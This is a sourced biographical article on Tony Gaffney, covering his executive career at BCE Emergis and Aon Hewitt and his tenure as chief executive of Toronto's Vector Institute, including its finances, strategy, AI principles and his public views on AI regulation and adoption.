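# Tony Gaffney, president and CEO of the Vector Institute from 2023 to 2025

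## Education and executive posts before the Vector Institute

Tony Gaffney is a business executive who studied engineering in Dublin and was president and chief executive of the Vector Institute, an artificial intelligence (AI) institute in Toronto, from January 2023 to March 2025. Before that he led three companies in Canada (Bell Nexxia, BCE Emergis and Aon Hewitt Canada) and worked in consulting and executive search. He has also been a corporate director. None of his biographies lists an earlier post in AI research. Most of the public record of his career consists of press releases and profiles from organisations he worked for or advised, which are much more useful for establishing when a job began than how it went.

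The Vector Institute is a non-profit that launched in 2017. It does AI research, trains AI specialists, and helps businesses, hospitals and public bodies use AI. Zonebourse's *Anthony Gaffney*, a page on a financial data site, names Tomi Poutanen and Jordan Jacobs as its founders. The federal government, the province of Ontario and sponsors fund the institute. The sponsors are companies that pay to support Vector and take part in its programmes. The federal money comes through the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, which began in 2017 and also funds two sister institutes, Mila in Montréal and Amii in Edmonton.

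### Education

Gaffney holds an engineering degree (B.A.I.) and an M.A., both from Trinity College Dublin. Biographies spanning two decades list these degrees, from Light Reading's *Gaffney Takes Over at BCE Emergis* (2003), a reprinted company announcement, to the Vector Institute's *Tony Gaffney*. They don't give the years, the branch of engineering or the subject of the M.A.

He later completed the directors' programme at the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management, which leads to the ICD.D, a Canadian qualification for board members. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Tony Gaffney* also lists executive studies in human–computer interaction at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). No other profile mentions MIT, and the foundation doesn't say when he took the studies or how long they lasted. "Executive studies" usually means a short course for managers, not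 a degree.

### Early career and Bell Nexxia

The decade in which Gaffney started work is uncertain. The 2003 announcement credited him with more than 20 years of experience, which would put the start in the early 1980s. Aon Hewitt (2012) described a "20-year career", which would put it around 1992.

Gaffney's first known employers were Andersen Consulting (now Accenture), SHL Systemhouse, an Ottawa company that assembled computer systems for clients, and the American telephone company MCI. There are no dates for any of these jobs, and the titles are vague. The jobs were described in 2003 as "leadership positions" and by 2012 as international leadership positions, while Vector's profile describes him as a "Global executive" with MCI. The Asia Pacific Foundation lists "SHL Europe" among his employers, so at least some of his SHL work was probably in Europe. All of these descriptions come from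 organisations with a reason to present him well, and it is hard to tell how senior he was without job titles from the time.

The dates are firmer from 2002, when Gaffney joined Bell Nexxia, which sold communications services to large businesses. Its parent, BCE, also owned Bell Canada, the country's biggest telephone company. Gaffney became Bell Nexxia's president and chief executive. According to the announcement Light Reading carried, he redefined the company's strategy for large customers and brought in a "more customer-centric business model". The announcement includes no figures to support this, and he had at most 16 months to do it.

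### BCE Emergis

In May 2003 Gaffney moved to another BCE company, BCE Emergis in Montréal. This is the best documented of his jobs because Emergis was listed on the Toronto Stock Exchange, so reporters, regulators and lawyers wrote about it, as did its own press office. Dollar amounts below are Canadian unless marked otherwise.

Emergis handled claims, payments and loans electronically for insurers and banks and provided related security services, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Bell Canada Enterprises Inc*. In August 2002, the year before Gaffney arrived, the insurer Sun Life renewed an agreement with Emergis worth $30 million over three years, BCE Emergis (2002) announced. Under the agreement, Emergis ran the electronic side of Sun Life's drug benefits, its "cornerstone product" in Canada, and Sun Life consolidated the routing of its dental claims with the company.

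Emergis had only recently recovered from the dot-com crash. Its shares traded above $140 in early 2000 and between $5 and $10 by late 2002, according to IT Business' *BCE Emergis to focus on health, finance*. Pierre Blouin, who became chief executive in May 2002, blamed the market, but also said the company had chased acquisitions and carried far too many products. In 2002 management cut 17 product lines and laid off more than a fifth of the staff. Blouin then focused the 2003 plan on customers in health and financial services.

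Emergis had made a profit for three quarters in a row by the time Gaffney was appointed. Michael Sabia, who chaired the board, credited this to Blouin, to the chief operating officer Christian Trudeau and to the employees. The Asia Pacific Foundation's profile lists "operational turnarounds" among the things Gaffney led across several posts, including the one at Emergis, but Emergis had returned to profit before his appointment.

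According to The Wire Report, Gaffney replaced Blouin, who left to run Bell's consumer business as BCE and Bell Canada reorganised their top management. Gaffney started on 14 May 2003. The announcement mentioned his background in outsourcing and consulting but set no public targets for him.

What he wanted to do with the company became clearer at a press conference on the plan for 2004, which IT Business covered. Trudeau had stepped down that week, and Gaffney now held the title of president as well. He expected spending on electronic business to grow in a few areas, above all claims payments and loan processing, and the plan followed from that:

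- In health, Emergis would add electronic payments and the automatic assessment of dental claims, adapt its workers' compensation system for property and casualty insurers, and look for more work on government claims.
- In finance, it would launch its lending platform commercially, enlarge its sales force and offer an automated mortgage service in the United States.

Gaffney also conceded that many customers were struggling to adopt electronic services, because the new services had to work with their existing systems. Emergis's answer was to sell more complete packages, even if that meant processing paper alongside the electronic claims. Mark Quigley, an analyst at the research firm Yankee Group in Canada, thought this sensible, arguing that companies selling ready-made packages tend to end up competing on price, while spending time consulting with customers builds closer ties. The plan was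 still largely a continuation of the strategy under Blouin, when Emergis had settled on health and finance a year earlier.

Emergis expected revenue of $390 million to $430 million in 2004. Its chief financial officer, John Valentini, said the company would lose $62 million of the previous year's revenue to lower returns from an agreement to distribute older Bell Canada services, its earlier sale of some products, and a stronger Canadian dollar.

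The main break with the past was in the United States, a market Emergis had entered in 2000 with an agreement to buy United Payors & United Providers. That company's network processed claims between insurers and health care providers, the legal magazine Lexpert reported at the time. Emergis planned to sell its electronic services through the network. "That synergy has not been realized," Gaffney told the press conference, and he said a sale was among the options. Unlike the Canadian business, the American unit depended on commercial agreements with hospitals and doctors rather than on processing. It brought in about 40 percent of the company's business. A year earlier, Quigley had suggested that growth in the United States might decide the company's future.

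In early January 2004 the New York company MultiPlan agreed to buy Emergis's U.S. health unit for US$213 million, according to ThinkAdvisor's *MultiPlan Agrees to Acquire U.S. Health* (2004). Both businesses rented out their networks of doctors and hospitals to insurers and to employers that ran their own health plans. Together they would cover 4,400 hospitals and 400,000 doctors. Lexpert reported that the deal closed on 4 March, for cash. Of the events at Emergis in these years, the sale has the clearest link to Gaffney, who had publicly raised the possibility a few months earlier. It is not known whether the idea was his, the board's or BCE's.

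BCE then sold its entire stake in Emergis. It held 65,906,781 shares, about 63.8 percent of the total, according to the British Columbia Securities Commission's *MRRS Decision Document*. On 26 May 2004 it sold the same number of subscription receipts at $5.40 each to underwriters led by National Bank Financial, for about $356 million before costs, according to Lexpert. Each receipt would convert into one Emergis share once Emergis committed to a special cash payment of $1.45 a share to its shareholders. Until then, an escrow agent held the money and the shares. If Emergis did not make that commitment, the investors would get their money back with interest.

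On 16 June the shareholders approved a $150 million reduction in the capital on the company's books, which allowed the payment, and the board confirmed it the same day, according to The Paypers' *BCE Completes Sale of BCE Emergis* (2004). BCE's shares passed to the holders of the receipts.

The $356 million went to BCE for shares it owned, not to Emergis or its chief executive. Neither Lexpert's account of the sale nor the regulators' decision mentions Gaffney.

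It is unclear when or why Gaffney left Emergis. Zonebourse gives 2005 as the end of a single entry covering both Bell Nexxia and Emergis, and his own biographies give neither a date nor a reason. François Côté was president and chief executive by January 2008, when the telecommunications company Telus bought Emergis, according to Cartt.ca's *Telus names new president for Quebec*. Telus paid $8.25 a share, the price in its *Offer to Purchase for Cash* (2007), which was about 19 percent above the market price before the announcement. That price is weak evidence of how Emergis did under Gaffney, because the company had changed chief executives at least once since then.

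### Accenture, Aon Hewitt and executive search

Gaffney's next known post was at Accenture, an early employer, where he was a managing partner in the Toronto office before he joined Aon Hewitt in 2012. No biography dates the Accenture job or describes his work there, so little is known about the seven or so years after Emergis.

Gaffney became chief executive of Aon Hewitt Canada on 5 June 2012. Aon Hewitt advised employers on pay, pensions and health benefits, and ran such programmes for them. It was formed in October 2010, when Hewitt Associates merged with Aon Consulting. The next month it put Paul Rangecroft in charge of consulting in Canada (Aon Hewitt, 2010). Gaffney's title covered the whole Canadian company, so he may have taken a wider job and not simply succeeded Rangecroft.

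Aon Hewitt wanted Gaffney to lead an expansion and strengthen its position in the Canadian market. He reported to the global chief executive, Kristi Savacool, who saw "tremendous potential for growth" there. Gaffney argued that employers needed benefits that would attract people but were still affordable. According to later profiles, he also sat on the firm's global executive committee. The profiles give no figures for revenue, clients or staff in Canada, so it is unclear whether the expansion happened. Zonebourse lists his departure as January 2016, but no company statement confirms this.

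Two years after that date, Gaffney was working in executive search, finding senior managers for other companies. Odgers Berndtson hired him as a managing partner to lead its work with boards and chief executives, according to Hunt Scanlon's *Odgers Berndtson Adds Former Aon Hewitt, Canada CEO* (2018). Gaffney said at the time that boards were giving more priority to talent than ever before, and that companies going through large changes needed a succession plan. Zonebourse lists him at the firm from 2017 to September 2019, but these dates may be unreliable. It also lists him as the firm's chief executive in Canada, which is almost certainly wrong, since both Hunt Scanlon and another entry on the same Zonebourse page give that title to Carl Lovas.

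Most accounts of Gaffney's career now omit Odgers Berndtson, including the profiles from Vector, the Asia Pacific Foundation, OECD.AI (*Tony Gaffney*) and Statecraft (*Tony Gaffney*). Someone who read only one of these would think Aon Hewitt was his last executive post at a large firm before Vector.

Gaffney also founded Lambay Group, "a board and business advisory company" according to his OECD.AI profile, and is its chief executive. The only date for its founding comes from *Tony Gaffney*, a page on The Org, a site that collects company organisation charts, which lists him as running the firm since January 2016. If that is right, he was already running Lambay between his posts at Aon Hewitt and Odgers Berndtson, but the 2018 notice of his move to Odgers Berndtson does not mention it. None of the profiles names a client or gives the firm's size. Between Odgers Berndtson and Vector, from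 roughly September 2019 to January 2023, his only recorded business roles are Lambay and a seat on one company board.

According to Vector's profile, Gaffney led a project with more than 30 board chairs, called "High Performance in the Boardroom", to look at the future of corporate governance. The project probably took place during these years, but the profile does not give its date or outcome.

Both the Asia Pacific Foundation and Statecraft write that Gaffney held chief executive roles in "multi-billion-dollar enterprises", and the foundation adds that he was responsible for profit and loss at businesses of between $50 million and $3 billion. Neither links these figures to particular jobs. Emergis, with its forecast of about $400 million, falls well within the foundation's range, but "multi-billion-dollar" better describes the parent companies, BCE and Aon.

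### Company boards

Gaffney's biographies differ most plainly on one board seat. Vector Institute lists "Loblaws", the grocery company, among the boards on which he served. Hunt Scanlon in 2018 and OECD.AI's profile list President's Choice Bank instead, and Zonebourse dates the bank seat from 2013 to June 2018. The bank was then a Loblaw subsidiary, so most likely he sat on the bank's board and Vector's profile gives the better-known name of the parent. Statecraft says he worked at chief executive or board level "within" organisations including Loblaw, which could describe either position.

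Zonebourse also lists Gaffney as a director of HyperBlock, a cryptocurrency mining company, until April 2019. None of his biographies mentions the role. Because the site made a mistake about Odgers Berndtson, this entry needs confirmation.

By January 2018, Hunt Scanlon listed Gaffney as a former board member of the Toronto Region Board of Trade, two private schools (Bishop Strachan and Crescent) and Canada's Walk of Fame, and as a former member of the cabinet of the charity United Way.

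Gaffney's longest board post was at Altus Group, a Toronto company that sells data, software and advice to commercial property investors. He joined the board in 2012, the year he went to Aon Hewitt, and chaired its human resource and compensation committee from 2015 to 2022, which fits his work on pay and benefits. When he and another director, Diane MacDiarmid, prepared to step down, Altus Group (2024) said that during their tenure the company had changed from a collection of property services into a provider of "AI-enabled Intelligence as a Service". It credited both with important roles in overseeing the change, but this praise comes from a farewell press release that contains no specific decision of his. Altus is the only one of his posts before Vector whose description involves AI.

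Gaffney did not stand for re-election to the Altus board at the shareholders' meeting on 1 May 2024. By then he had held both the board seat and the Vector job for more than 15 months.

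## Running the Vector Institute, January 2023 to March 2025

### The appointment

Gaffney was Vector's second chief executive. The first, Garth Gibson, started in January 2018. He had been a professor of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, and Vector chose him for his mix of scientific and commercial experience (Vector Institute, 2017).

On 3 August 2022 Vector announced that Gibson did not want a second five-year term and would step down on 3 January 2023. The board had already begun an external search, according to the Vector Institute's *CEO Update* (2022). If it had not found a successor by January, Alan Veerman, the chief operations and finance officer, would stand in. BetaKit's trade-press report *Vector Institute taps seasoned executive Tony Gaffney to lead AI hub* dates the start of the search to late August, which is probably a mistake.

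By his own account, Gibson left the institute in good shape. It had more than 700 researchers, 45 industry sponsors and recent commitments of long-term funding. Gaffney's job was not a turnaround, the kind of work some of his profiles mention.

On 4 January 2023, the day after Gibson's term ended, the Vector Institute (2023) named Gaffney as his successor, with a five-year term starting on 16 January. Chaviva Hosek, who chaired the board's human resources and compensation committee, said Gaffney was chosen because he had worked with all parts of the economy and understood new technologies such as AI, which would help Vector support Canadian businesses as they adopted AI. Gaffney said he wanted to build on Canada's research and make its businesses and public institutions "better at using AI than their counterparts around the world".

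Ed Clark, the chair of the board, added a second reason a few months later, in the Vector Institute's *Annual Report 2022-2023* (2023). Vector was working with sponsors, governments and regulators on principles for governing AI, and Clark called Gaffney "uniquely suited" to that job. His evidence was again Gaffney's long experience as a chief executive. Both he and Hosek credited Gaffney with an in-depth understanding of AI, but neither gave an example.

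The choice of a business executive makes more sense given a change in federal funding. The first phase of the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy put $125 million into research and talent from 2017 to 2022. The second phase, launched in 2021, is worth $443.8 million over ten years, and part of it pays Vector, Mila and Amii to help companies develop and use AI. These figures come from the *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal department in charge of the strategy.

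### What the post involved

Vector advertised the job on its website in 2022, but no copy of the advertisement has been found. The job's duties have to be pieced together from annual reports, accounts and strategy papers.

As chief executive, Gaffney answered to the board. In March 2024 the board had eight directors, drawn from universities, research, the public sector and business, and he was not among them. He headed a leadership team of ten, including himself, with separate executives for finance and operations, AI engineering, health, industry and academic partnerships, according to *Helping Canada Win at AI* (2024), the institute's annual report for his first full year.

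A research director led Vector's research. Graham Taylor, an engineering professor at the University of Guelph, held that post when Gaffney arrived, and Daniel Roy, a statistician at the University of Toronto, succeeded him during 2023-24. Most of Vector's faculty members hold university appointments, so its chief executive has less control over them than a company president has over staff. The Vector Institute's job advertisement *Scientific Director*, which seems to date from after Gaffney's time, places the scientific director under the president and CEO but leaves that person to direct the research. If the arrangement was similar under Gaffney, he was responsible for the research programme but did not decide what its researchers studied.

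Much of the rest of Gaffney's job was raising money and providing services in return. Sponsors expected training, joint projects and access to potential recruits. Small companies could join FastLane, a programme of workshops and technical help. Hospitals worked with Vector on data and on testing AI models. Gaffney also represented the institute to governments. In his last year he took part in a ministerial roundtable on AI in the federal public service, according to the Vector Institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025).

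### Growth in research

Vector grew steadily while Gaffney ran it. Its three annual reports give these counts of its research community:

| | 2022-23 | 2023-24 | 2024-25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty members | 41 | 46 | 47 |
| Faculty affiliates | 102 | 133 | 140 |
| Postdoctoral fellows | 57 | 58 | 51 |
| Graduate researchers | 451 | 560 | 649 |
| Undergraduates | 51 | 63 | 75 |
| Total | 702 | 860 | 962 |

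The total rose by 37 percent in two years, but graduate students made up about three quarters of the increase. Vector added six faculty members and ended with fewer postdoctoral fellows than it started with. Its count of papers at leading conferences and journals went from more than 330 in 2022-23 to more than 366 and then more than 369. The smaller rise in papers may partly reflect how long new students take to publish.

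Statecraft's profile of Gaffney credits his leadership with advancing Vector's "global research stature". The figures only weakly support that, because they show a larger institute but don't measure its standing against others, and Vector had already reached 700 researchers before he came. Recruitment also depended on the research directors, the universities and the federal programme that funds the research chairs held by 42 of the 46 faculty members in 2024.

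Vector also moved to the University of Toronto's new Schwartz Reisman Innovation Campus during 2023-24. It celebrated the move with its first Remarkable conference in February 2024, which drew more than 1,700 people in person and online. The book value of Vector's capital assets rose from $3.5 million to $9.4 million in 2023-24, probably in large part because of the move. A building like this takes years to plan, so Vector may well have chosen the new campus before Gaffney arrived.

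### Services to companies and hospitals

Vector reported supporting 341 Ontario organisations in 2023-24: 31 large companies, 250 small and medium-sized ones and 60 health organisations, including hospitals (Vector Institute (2024)).

The number of large sponsors rose only slightly, from 30 in March 2023 to 32 in March 2025. Merck Canada joined in February 2024 and Unilever in March 2025, and the bank CIBC moved up to the top tier of sponsorship in 2024. Existing sponsors made much more use of Vector, though. Vector reported 19,000 hours of "knowledge transfer" to their employees in 2022-23, 47,000 the next year and more than 50,000 in 2024-25, but it does not explain how it counts the hours.

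Vector launched FastLane in December 2021, under Gibson, and had 176 companies in it by March 2023. A year later it had more than 250 active members, but the report for 2024-25 lists "more than 175". It is unclear from the report whether FastLane shrank by almost a third or Vector changed how it counts members.

Much of Vector's work in health was helping hospitals check AI models before relying on them. Its engineers built CyclOps, a set of tools for evaluating models and monitoring them in use. Trillium Health Partners used it to compare a commercial tool for diagnosing strokes with a model of its own. A team at University Health Network in Toronto used it to find and correct bias in an algorithm that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Vector also signed 12 data-sharing agreements with hospitals and research partners over the two years. Vector's engineering and health teams are credited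 with all of this, and Gaffney's part was presumably to keep the work funded and staffed.

The federal evaluation comes closest to an outside assessment of these services, although ISED also pays for some of them. It found that 95 percent of the people Vector trained in 2023-24 and 82 percent in 2024-25 gained new skills or knowledge, against a target of 50 to 70 percent. Across the three institutes, small companies wanted more help than the institutes could give, and some industry partners wanted more support in the later stages of bringing a product to market.

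Vector's annual reports also contain impressive numbers about Ontario's AI economy, but these are weak evidence of what Vector or Gaffney achieved. The estimate of new AI jobs fell from 20,634 in 2022-23 to 8,539 the next year, then doubled to 17,196. For 2023-24, Vector and the consulting firm Deloitte calculated the figure by multiplying the average number of jobs created at the companies they surveyed by the number of AI companies in the province. An estimate like that could swing a lot from year to year, and Vector linked the fall partly to weaker global demand for AI workers.

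### Funding and accounts

In late June 2023, Ontario promised Vector up to $27 million, the first large funding announcement of Gaffney's tenure. The money was meant to connect more companies with Vector's engineers and researchers and to help smaller firms compete, according to the Ontario Centre of Innovation's *Ontario Supporting More Innovation in Growing Tech Sector* (2023). Gaffney thanked the province for its "strong commitment", and the Vector Institute (2023) called the grant a major milestone.

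It is unclear how much of this was Gaffney's doing. The grant came from a $107 million programme that was already in the provincial budget of April 2022 (Vector Institute, *2022 Ontario Budget includes $107M for critical technology initiatives*, 2022), almost nine months before he started. He may have helped to win Vector's share, but there is no public account of the negotiations.

The financial year ends on 31 March, so the first column below includes only about the first ten weeks of Gaffney's tenure, and the last extends almost four weeks past its end. The figures come from the 2023-24 annual report and the Vector Institute's *2024-25 Financials* (2025).

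| $ million | 2022-23 | 2023-24 | 2024-25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario grants | 4.6 | 6.5 | 8.1 |
| Federal grants | 12.2 | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| Industry partners | 9.5 | 9.9 | 9.1 |
| Total revenue, including other sources | 29.9 | 35.3 | 36.9 |
| Spending | 28.5 | 34.0 | 42.7 |
| Surplus or deficit | 1.3 | 1.4 | −5.9 |
| Net assets at year end | 52.9 | 54.3 | 48.4 |

Revenue grew by $7 million over the two years, and about half of the increase came from Ontario. Industry contributed slightly less than before, and its share of revenue fell from 32 to 25 percent. The decline is a little surprising, given that the board had hired Gaffney for his industry experience. But Hosek had talked about helping businesses adopt AI, not about raising more money from them, and the training hours, which are closer to that goal, look better than the sponsorship income.

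Most of the deficit in the last year came from the $5.4 million Vector spent on PAICE, the Pan-Canadian AI Compute Environment, a national project to give AI researchers more computing power. Without that item the deficit would have been about $450,000. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada leads the project jointly with Vector and several other organisations. Its main activities ran one to two years late, and ISED's evaluation attributed the delays mostly to procurement, the number of organisations involved and a shortage of equipment. Even after the deficit, Vector had net assets worth more than a year's spending.

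### The AI Trust and Safety Principles

On 14 June 2023, five months after Gaffney started, the Vector Institute (2023) published six principles for organisations that develop or use AI:

1. AI should benefit people and the planet. Developers should consider who has access to it and how it affects work, education, competition and the environment.
2. AI systems should reflect democratic values. They need safeguards for human rights, the rule of law, equity, diversity and inclusion, and they should comply with the law.
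3. AI systems must respect the privacy and security interests of individuals, in ways that suit the system's intended use.
4. AI systems should stay robust, secure and safe for as long as they are in use. This means assessing their risks continually and sharing responsibility among everyone in the supply chain.
5. Oversight should include responsible disclosure, so that citizens and consumers can understand what an AI system has produced and challenge it.
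6. Organisations should be accountable for the systems they deploy or operate, and government regulation is necessary.

The first principle also rules out developing harmful AI. Vector gives two examples: lethal autonomous weapons, and manipulative methods of holding people's attention, including political coercion. This is the most concrete commitment in the document, because it specifies things that an organisation following the principles would not build. The other five principles mostly state values and leave each organisation to work out what they require. Vector presented the principles as a starting point for companies writing their own policies, and promised to update its own code of conduct.

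Vector based the principles on the approach to ethical AI of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, and started from the OECD's definition of an AI system. In the May 2023 version, that was a machine-based system that can influence its environment by producing predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives. Vector acknowledged that the OECD was already revising the definition.

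Vector also drew on Managing AI Risk, a project from the autumn of 2022 in which it discussed several kinds of risk with companies and regulators, so some of the groundwork predated Gaffney's tenure. The published text names no author, though Gaffney presumably approved it as chief executive. His message in that summer's annual report encouraged companies to follow established best practices while governments worked on legislation.

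The venture capital firm Radical Ventures drew on the principles, and on technical advice from Vector, to develop a framework for investors to assess young AI companies. In 2024-25 Vector's engineers published a playbook that applies the principles to five stages of product development.

### The new strategy

In his message for the 2023-24 annual report, Gaffney wrote that Vector was refreshing its multi-year strategy and would finish later in 2024. The result was the Vector Institute's *Advancing Canada’s Remarkable Lead in AI*. It has no date, but it mentions the Nobel Prize in Physics that Geoffrey Hinton, Vector's chief scientific advisor, shared in October 2024, and Gaffney signed it as chief executive. It set four objectives:

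- **Research:** strengthen Vector's position in AI research, partly by sharing appointments with leading institutions and companies, and secure computing power and data for its researchers and partners.
- **Industry:** help partner organisations excel at AI, with a platform that makes new research and tools easier to use.
- **Health:** become a world leader in health AI through more hospital partnerships and better practices for access to health data.
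- **The Ontario AI sector:** adapt Vector's programmes to help start-ups grow, attract funding and find skilled staff.

Most of this built on work Vector was already doing. The main new idea was a licence for AI tools that would balance "open science and exclusivity" by giving partners early access to models and techniques. Only months earlier, in its 2023-24 annual report, Vector had described open source as crucial and listed the software it had released for anyone to use. The licence would give partners more for their support but make Vector's work somewhat less open, and the strategy does not specify what would remain open.

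The strategy also has no budget, deadlines or numerical targets, so it would be hard to judge whether Vector met its objectives. It is one of the things Vector produced in these two years that are most clearly linked to Gaffney, since he announced it and set out its objectives under his own name, but he had at most a few months to carry it out.

### Departure and succession

On 5 March 2025, Vector announced that Gaffney would become Special Advisor to the Chair the next day. He had been chief executive for just under 26 months, and his term had almost three years left.

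According to the Vector Institute's *CEO Update* (2025), Gaffney would focus in the new role on promoting AI as a way to raise Canada's productivity. He said he was "passionate" about this, and that Canada could lose its early lead if it hesitated to adopt AI. Clark praised his "vision" in seeing the link between adoption and productivity. Neither explained why Gaffney could not do this work as chief executive, or mentioned the original five-year term. There is no known independent account of the decision, so Vector is the only source for the reason behind the change.

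Vector had given five months' notice of Gibson's departure and named a possible stand-in. Gaffney's departure took effect within a day, and the announcement said only that the institute would carry on while it looked for a new chief executive.

The search took less than six weeks. The Vector Institute (2025) appointed Glenda Crisp on 15 April, and she started on 21 April. She had been head of data and analytics at Thomson Reuters. Before that, she had worked at National Australia Bank and spent 17 years at TD Bank, where her posts included chief data officer. Clark cited her record of leading technology change across large organisations and her understanding of how to put data and AI to practical use. The board had again chosen an industry executive over an academic, but unlike Gaffney, Crisp had spent her career in data and technology.

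## Public positions on AI, advisory roles and work since leaving Vector

Gaffney's known public comments on AI date from his time at Vector and come from a magazine interview, two events in February 2024 and statements that Vector published. He made them all as the head of an institute that promotes AI adoption, so they are better evidence of what he argued for than of any private doubts.

### Trust, rules and explainability

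The fullest account of his views is in Alex Panousis's *Beyond the Code, part 1*, an undated interview for the Canadian marketing magazine Strategy. The interview probably took place in the second half of 2024 or early 2025. Panousis and Gaffney discussed Ontario's Bill 194, which the province tabled in May 2024, and Gaffney used a figure that appears in Vector's 2023-24 annual report, which contains data from July 2024. He was still chief executive, so they spoke before March 2025.

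Gaffney argued that regulation helps AI adoption as long as it leaves room for innovation. He reasoned that rules protecting the public lead people to trust AI, that this trust makes them willing to use it, and that wide use brings economic growth.

Panousis asked Gaffney about Bill 194, the Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector Act, and described his support as unequivocal. But in the quoted answer, Gaffney only praises "a balanced approach" and mentions no provision of the bill. The bill was also easy for him to support because, as its title indicates, it was about public bodies. His answer is therefore a poor guide to the rules he would have accepted for the companies that sponsored Vector.

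Gaffney was more specific about regulation on 15 February 2024, during a panel at the Empire Club of Canada, a Toronto speakers' forum. The moderator, Vector co-founder Jordan Jacobs, gave each speaker about ten seconds to say whether regulation should be top-down, voluntary or something else. According to the transcript, *Charting Canada's AI Future* (Empire Club of Canada, 2024), Gaffney wanted "light regulation on top" for broad issues such as data, with each sector adapting its existing rules for high-impact products and services.

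This approach uses regulators who already know their fields, such as health or transport. But companies in every sector use the same few general-purpose models, and no sector regulator is responsible for the models themselves. Gaffney's light general layer of regulation would have to deal with them, but data was the only example he gave of what it would cover. Vector also supported a voluntary code of conduct for advanced generative AI. The institute reported that it advised the federal government on the code and signed it in the autumn of 2023.

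Gaffney also told Panousis that organisations must deal with compliance and explainability "upfront". A model is explainable if people can understand how it works and why it produced a given output. "You can't reverse-engineer these principles after the fact," he said. His argument is convincing for compliance, since a company can decide early which data it may use and who is responsible for the result. It is less convincing for explainability, because nobody designs large generative models to be easy to explain, and researchers mostly study them after training. Vector's own engineers built FlexModel, a tool for such research.

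Gaffney advised training staff according to their jobs, starting with the board, and involving people from human resources, finance, marketing, ethics and risk as well as technology.

### The case against hesitation

Gaffney told Panousis that Canadians were among the people most anxious about adopting AI, but that 61 percent of the Canadian chief executives surveyed had started using it to improve their products and services. An Ipsos survey gives good support to his claim about anxiety. A speaker from the Dais, a think tank at Toronto Metropolitan University, told the Empire Club that only 32 percent of Canadians in the survey saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI, which placed Canada second-last of 28 countries.

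The 61 percent is more doubtful. It matches a figure in Vector's 2023-24 annual report, but that figure appears in a snapshot of Ontario's AI sector. It is the share of surveyed chief executives who said their companies had commercialised AI products or services, or used AI to sell their core ones. The report's notes on job numbers, which also draw on survey results, refer to "AI-related" companies in Ontario. If the 61 percent came from the same survey, it mostly measures how many AI-related companies sell AI or use it to sell their other products and services.

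Figures for ordinary businesses are far lower. Using Statistics Canada data, the Dais put AI use at 3.7 percent of Canadian businesses and nearly 20 percent of those with more than 100 employees. *Carney picks big-name researchers and investors for new AI advisory council* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that the federal government's starting point in June 2026 was still only 12 percent. Most readers would have taken Gaffney to mean Canadian companies in general, although he said "surveyed".

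He also spoke generously of the banks, several of which sponsored Vector. He told Panousis that Canada's top five were "global leaders in AI adoption". In the annual report he had written that two of Vector's banking partners ranked among the top adopters in their industry.

By March 2025, he was warning against the Canadian caution he had earlier explained. In the statement announcing his new role, he said it was time for businesses to "move forward decisively with AI implementation" and turn Canada's research lead into prosperity (Vector Institute, 2025). His emphasis had changed, but he still spoke of responsible AI.

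Canada was behind, ranking 20th of 38 countries in the Dais's comparison, and Danish businesses were nearly five times as likely as Canadian ones to use AI. But hesitation may not have been the main reason. According to the Dais, more than 70 percent of businesses were still working out how AI could help them, and small ones struggled to pay for the data systems and skills they needed.

Mara Lederman, an economist who co-founded the hospital AI company Signal 1, told the same audience that weak competition lets many Canadian companies pass on higher costs instead of adopting technology to cut them. Hospital executives had asked her why they should free up beds when they were not paid for treating more people. If she and the Dais are right, telling executives to be decisive would achieve less than training their staff or changing their incentives. Vector's courses and its help for small companies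 at least addressed the shortage of skills.

### Gaffney and Geoffrey Hinton

Geoffrey Hinton, Vector's chief scientific advisor and its most prominent figure, had a much darker view of AI. He is one of the scientists behind modern AI, and he left Google in 2023 to warn about its dangers. On 3 May 2023, days after his warnings appeared in The New York Times, the Vector Institute (2023) published an unsigned response. The institute denied any contradiction between his cautions and its mission, and called it "unhelpful" either to ignore the risks of AI or to pause all AI research. It argued that learning to deploy AI responsibly was the best protection against misuse, and called on governments to enact principles for trustworthy AI.

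Gaffney had been chief executive for less than four months. He presumably approved the statement, but nobody has identified him as its author.

Vector's argument was about harm done by people who misuse AI. At a Vector dinner on 7 February 2024, Hinton described another fear, that people will soon be dealing with things smarter than they are and have "no practical experience of this". A hospital that deploys AI carefully protects its patients but does little to reduce that danger.

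Gaffney spoke at the same dinner. According to BetaKit's *Vector Institute leaders chart AI hub's progress and the challenges that remain*, he asked for continued efforts to attract talent, support for that talent, and a new national strategy that prioritized AI compute and national datasets. He reasoned that researchers would not come to a country that could not give them what they needed.

Someone then asked Hinton how he reconciled his belief that AI threatens humanity's existence with Vector's work helping companies adopt it. He answered that it "might actually be rational to stop AI now", but that this would not happen because nations compete and the technology is too valuable. He said the best anyone could do was to stay slightly ahead of it and put "serious resources" into finding out whether it can be made safe.

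The two positions are partly compatible. If no country can stop AI by itself, Canada gains little by staying out, and AI safety researchers need computing power too. But Hinton concluded that safety research needed serious money, and Gaffney's list, as BetaKit reported it, had no separate item for safety. More compute and talent could also speed up the development that Hinton feared.

Another speaker, Vector faculty member Gillian Hadfield, wanted to treat applied AI differently from the most powerful new models, and suggested a register for the largest ones. A government could then block a model's deployment until it knew enough about the model. Most of Vector's work with companies and hospitals was on applied AI, where Gaffney's ideas about trust and sector rules make good sense. Hinton's warning was about systems more capable than people. A register might fit into Gaffney's "light regulation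 on top", but he did not say whether he supported one.

Gaffney said very little about catastrophic risk in general. Eight days after the dinner, Jacobs asked the Empire Club panel about regulation, listing existential risk along with job losses, malicious use, bias and election misinformation. Gaffney had just a few seconds to answer and spoke only about how to regulate. In September 2023 he had mentioned AI's "potential risks" without naming any. He was slightly more specific in his message in the 2023-24 annual report, warning that generative AI was open to misuse "in the hands of the wrong people". He did not discuss a loss of human control over AI in any of these comments, or say whether he thought Hinton was right.

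Vector publicised its researchers' work on the dangers of AI while Gaffney ran it. Hinton, Hadfield and three Vector colleagues helped write a paper on managing extreme AI risks, which came out before the international AI safety summit of November 2023. Hinton and Hadfield also contributed to a statement on preventing dangerous AI development, drafted in Beijing in March 2024, according to the Vector Institute's *AI Policy, regulation, and thought leadership*.

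### The campaign for AI compute and data

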